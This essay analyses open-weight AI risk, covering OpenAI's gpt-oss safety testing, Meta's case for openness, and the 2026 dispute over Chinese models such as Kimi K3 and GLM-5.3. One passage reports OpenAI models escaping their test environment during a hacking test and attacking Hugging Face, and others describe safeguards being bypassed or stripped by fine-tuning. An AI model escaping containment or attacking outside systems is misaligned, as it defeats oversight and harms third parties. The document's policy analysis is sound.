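OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers saw a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. It added training data on faulty procedures, created the test that uses unpublished ones, replaced an outdated virology test and separated refusals from genuine failures in its reported scores.

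The model card also lists the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected. One was to let the model attempt every test several times and keep the best result. OpenAI had done this on some tests and expected little benefit from doing it on the others. Another was to measure what an attacker could do by combining models, using gpt-oss to answer whatever a closed model refused. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refused the harmless questions that made up most of its tests, so the results would show little about real malicious tasks.

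The third concerned the test on published procedures, which a reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop from the High threshold because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, saying it gave a signal that no other test did. Keeping it favoured release, since a model that fails a required test is less likely to count as High. The decision probably did not change the outcome, because gpt-oss also fell short of experts on the new test that the reviewers had led OpenAI to add.

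Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for doing the fine-tuning and for publishing the advice it had rejected. He also recalled that OpenAI had once committed to testing all its frontier models just as rigorously, but had not done so and had then quietly removed the commitment. The policy researcher David Manheim thought OpenAI had released gpt-oss about as responsibly as possible, which he called "a very low bar".

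### Does the safety case hold?

OpenAI's testing shows how quickly a standard based only on marginal risk can loosen. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528, the strongest open model available when SecureBio began testing. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI used them to support its conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss had fallen, though the model was no less dangerous than before. thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that this cycle can then repeat.

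Wallace and colleagues acknowledged the problem and recommended considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI's High threshold is supposed to provide a fixed limit. This is a good answer as long as OpenAI would have withheld the model had it crossed the threshold, a condition thezvi also attached to his approval of the two tests. But the limit is not entirely fixed, because OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High-capability system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first establish that the risks have changed, say so publicly and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the risks.

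It is also hard to tell how far below the High threshold gpt-oss was. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but in July 2025, less than three weeks before the launch, it began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The threshold therefore lay somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was close to o3. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests but thought there was about a 25% chance that people would later conclude gpt-oss had been High. He still thought releasing it made the world safer on balance. OpenAI did not base its decision only on the comparison with o3, and the model's poor results on faulty procedures are separate evidence that it was below High. However, High is defined by how much a model helps novices, and none took part in the study.

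The gpt-oss weights will stay the same while attackers' methods improve, and no test in 2025 could include techniques that nobody had invented yet. OpenAI tried to allow for this by using its best training methods and by testing several other ways of getting more out of the model in cybersecurity, none of which added more than four percentage points. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that someone might gain more by training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Newer and better open models also keep appearing, so an attacker in 2026 would have less reason to spend money improving gpt-oss. That limits the damage from this release but makes the general problem worse. Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would reach High if AI kept improving at a similar pace, and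 called for safeguards that resist fine-tuning and for better defences against biological and cyber attacks.

Thezvi's main objection was that Chinese companies would distill gpt-oss, training their own models on its outputs. He thought this made the release a "huge mistake" even without any direct misuse. OpenAI had once given much the same concern as a reason to stay closed, but the model card does not discuss it. Before the launch, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told his followers that OpenAI had used only publicly known architectural components so that it could publish a useful model without revealing its secrets. That would protect the design of its closed models, but rivals could still train on gpt-oss's answers.

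### Meta's case for openness

Meta had been the leading American company in open-weight models. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them and find accidental faults. He thought that if everyone had access to similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to limit deliberate misuse by small bad actors. He also expected hostile states to steal closed models anyway.

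The argument about scrutiny is reasonable for ordinary faults, but the one about computing power is weaker for biology. More computing power may help a defender find and repair software flaws before an attacker uses them, but it does not by itself produce or distribute a vaccine in time to stop an outbreak. Zuckerberg was open about Meta's commercial interest. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so it stood to lose less revenue by publishing them than a company that did. It also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology.

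His test for misuse was whether a model could do more harm than information people could quickly find with a search engine. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports two trials that tested this with human participants. In cybersecurity, 62 employees, half of them novices and half experts, attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet and another with the internet and Llama. For chemical and biological weapons, two-person teams spent six hours writing fictional attack plans, some with Llama and some without. Neither trial found significant uplift. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison nevertheless listed no human trial for Meta. Wallace and colleagues also understated this work by citing the paper as an example of judging harm by refusals.

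Meta studied what people could do with its model but did not report first training it as a capable attacker might. OpenAI did that training but tested the resulting model on benchmarks instead of with human participants. A trial in which novices used a maliciously fine-tuned model would have come closer to answering the question both companies were trying to answer.

The licences differed more in their commercial terms than in their protection against misuse. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software, with a short usage policy. Meta's licence required any company whose services had more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, a restriction that Altman called "silly" when he announced the open model. Meta also banned uses such as weapons development, which gives the company grounds to sue but does not stop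 someone already planning a crime.

By the time gpt-oss appeared, Meta was becoming more cautious. Its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 said it would not release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attack. On July 30, six days before OpenAI's launch, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He denied having changed his mind, and he had said in 2024 that Meta might withhold a model if its abilities changed qualitatively. But he also told investors on July 30 that sharing very large models might mainly help competitors. In December, CNBC and Bloomberg reported that Meta was developing a model, code-named Avocado, that it might keep closed.

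## The 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by July 27. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that in Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but fell behind Claude Fable 5. Within days, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computers to serve them. Once the weights were published, any company with suitable hardware could run a model nearly as capable as the best American ones, and officials in Washington had to decide whether to object.

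### From Kimi K3 to the industry letter

One of the first prominent critics was Dean Ball, OpenAI's recently hired head of strategic futures. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes his July 17 post at length. Ball thought K3 was a very good model and that distillation could not explain away its performance. He called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable" and argued that they discourage investment in AI, so that the state would end up providing it. But he added that he might accept open weights at K3's level of marginal risk. These were one employee's views, and within about a week OpenAI had signed a letter that leaned toward the opposite view.

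The Trump administration had earlier explored putting Chinese AI companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively bar them from operating in the United States without a licence. Dellinger, citing Axios, wrote on July 20 that the administration might return to the idea, and that Trump had also considered an executive order making American companies responsible for the risks of hosting Chinese models. By July 25 the White House had accused Moonshot of large-scale theft from American companies, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

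The industry's answer, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Microsoft and Meta. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI and Google signed that weekend and are included in a later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By August 2 the list had grown to 235 companies, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and on July 27 it published Amodei's reply, *Our position on open-weights models*.

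### Whether open weights help defenders

The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". On safety, they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also argued that many outside researchers can find flaws in an open model, whereas a closed one can fail without anyone outside the company noticing, and that if everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

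Two events that summer supported them. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as a breach of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack, with real effort and the help of open-weight models. On either account, the defenders used open models against an attack by a closed developer's models. US export controls also forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. A security team that depended on them would have needed a substitute.

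But a developer can give defenders a capable model without publishing it. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits by itself, only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to anything similar. An open release would have given attackers and defenders the model on the same day. The drawback of selective access is that a private company chooses which defenders get the model, and it may leave out a small hospital or a foreign bank.

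Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, he argued, a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case, as the effort to produce Covid-19 vaccines had shown.

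The letter mentions cybersecurity several times but never biology, so Amodei had found a real gap. Zuckerberg's 2024 case for openness had the same weakness. Amodei's claim that a model might let someone make a weapon quickly is less certain, because the models in Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial did not detectably help novices with the core tasks. Amodei himself wanted testing before release to settle the question.

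### Two fears and three measures

Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Whether the weights are public makes no difference to this risk. He thought the most dangerous model might be one that a company trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army and security services.

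His second fear was that models would be misused in cyber or biological attacks, or would have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thought open-weight models from any country could be riskier in these ways than closed ones, for much the same reasons he had given the Senate.

Banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would address neither fear. It would not affect a secret military model, and Amodei pointed out that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A criminal could download the same file from a server abroad. This argument is sound as far as misuse is concerned, but some officials worry that the businesses themselves might build a model with hidden faults into their products or come to depend on a Chinese supplier, and it does not address those concerns.

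Amodei proposed three other measures. The first was to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. China makes few such chips itself, so he expected the restrictions to hold back its strongest models, including those that US law cannot otherwise reach. But a chip shortage may also give Chinese developers another reason to release their models openly. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that limited computing power makes open weights more attractive to Chinese companies, because other firms can then run the models on their own machines.

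The second was to act against "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei said it could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. The letter's signatories defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique, but they too wanted targeted legal measures against unlawful copying. The limits of lawful distillation remain in dispute.

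His third measure was mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

### Would a mandatory test amount to a ban?

Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The record supports this for open-weight models as a category. In 2023 he told the Senate that the open models available at the time carried limited risks, and Anthropic's 2025 proposals on biological risk did not restrict open weights. In the 2026 post he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

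Amodei's testing proposal could still block particular releases, as the tests he recommended in 2023 could have done. If a closed model and an open-weight model had the same dangerous knowledge of biology, and examiners tested each as an attacker would find it, the closed model might pass because of its safeguards, while the open-weight model would probably fail and be blocked. Amodei hoped that new training methods, including some from research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio, might make open-weight models safer, which would give their developers a way to pass the tests.

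The July post does not say what should happen to a model that fails, and Anthropic's other proposals differ on this. Axios reported that the company had proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release, which could presumably refuse approval. The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was weaker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so failing a test would not be enough by itself. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for outside testing and for government power to block risky training, which could stop a model before there were any weights to publish.

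Amodei's sentence is therefore accurate, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that Anthropic would let developers publish whatever they liked. He has consistently favoured rules that could prevent the release of a sufficiently dangerous open-weight model.

Applying such rules to Moonshot would be much harder. Amodei acknowledged that testing would work only if it were global and the Chinese Communist Party took part. He thought limited cooperation was possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. Without that cooperation, the United States could enforce the test mainly against American companies that host or use an untested Chinese model, which would be close to the ban Amodei had dismissed as useless against attackers.

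### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, responded to Ball's post before the letter appeared. He wrote that the leading closed laboratories, "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. This accusation covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. After OpenAI and Google signed the letter, Anthropic became the main target. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Sacks and others accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business model.

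Amodei replied that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". It counts in his favour that he publicly opposed the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly. However, the measures he supports would also help Anthropic. It has accused Chinese laboratories of training cheaper models on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation, and a crackdown would protect it from those rivals. Axios also noted that critics found Anthropic poorly placed to complain about copying, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

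Supporters of open weights also have interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Dellinger pointed to reports that Sacks had nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI. A closed developer can also use an open release against its competitors. In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 before the start-up Stability or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email was disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Willison (2026) published it in July 2026. OpenAI released no such model until gpt-oss, almost three years after the email, so the email is poor evidence of its reasons for that release. But it shows that Altman saw open weights partly as a way to keep competitors out, which is the motive Sacks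 attributed to people who oppose them.

### What OpenAI signed and what it released

Altman's own comments in 2026 were about competition between countries. According to the website Frontier Voices' summary of his remarks in India in February, he said he worried about the United States falling behind on open source and that "we should do more". OpenAI then signed the letter "quietly", in TechRadar's word, and its reasons can only be inferred. The letter largely repeats the case OpenAI had made for gpt-oss: wider access, customer control and American influence. Signing also distanced the company from Ball's post and Sacks's accusation without committing it to publish a model. The letter does not commit Meta to publish one either. Meta signed at the start, even though Zuckerberg had told investors a year earlier that sharing very large models might mainly help competitors.

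OpenAI still keeps its strongest models closed. The releases it listed between September 29 and November 4, 2026, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, include no successor to gpt-oss. Axios observed that Anthropic had been left alone to defend a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on.

OpenAI's leaders also sounded much like Amodei about cyberattacks. On August 17 the company's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A week earlier, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) had described the company's response, which was to give approved defenders special access to its best cyber models before attackers could use similar ones on a large scale.

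On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards and planned to release it with them. Those safeguards depend on Astra being closed, so broad access to it does not set a precedent for an open-weight release.

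### How far behind the open models are

The lag between closed and open models matters because it is the time defenders have to prepare. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared earlier closed models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two broader estimates of the lag, one from the research group Epoch AI and one that Mozilla calculated from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla promotes open-source AI and had signed the July letter.

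| Source | What was compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks: GLM-5.2 and closed models of February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attack on a simulated network: GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability: GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, citing Epoch AI | General capability index | About 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, using METR data | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |

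The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured in cybersecurity for models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that the result did not show whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026.

Kimi K3 did not match it. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested the model, with the American models' safeguards switched off so that refusals would not distort the comparison. K3 scored 32% on a test of building exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached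 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which suggests that it could break into small, poorly defended networks if someone gave it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

The next Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was considerably stronger. Z.ai announced it on August 14 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks of security testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 54.4% on the exploit test on which K3 had scored about 32% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 78%. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude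 with its safeguards on. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, but CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledged that the model's abilities could help defenders.

There is much less evidence on biology. The joint assessment of K3 covered only cybersecurity, and AISI cautioned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. The closest evidence comes from the non-profit SaferAI, which tested GLM-5.2 on both cybersecurity and biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks. The lack of refusals doesn't show that the model would make an attacker more capable, though, and Amodei's strongest argument is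 about biology, where the public knows least about these models.

### What Washington decided

By September Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian. Congress turned to promoting American alternatives. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would encourage the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

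On November 20 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. In their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. They found that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash used Chinese models because the models were inexpensive, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. This recommendation is narrower than a general ban, and it addresses the danger to users, which Amodei had left aside in his argument about bad actors.

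The chairmen also warned about misuse, writing that anyone could strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They cited breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, criminals are already using such models against serious targets, though the reports do not show how much the model helped the attacker.

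In their first group of recommendations, the chairmen proposed building an American alternative, because they found that no American open-weight model could compete on price and performance. Such a model could reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers. But attackers could download it just as easily, so it would not reduce misuse unless it was less capable or harder to modify than its Chinese rivals.
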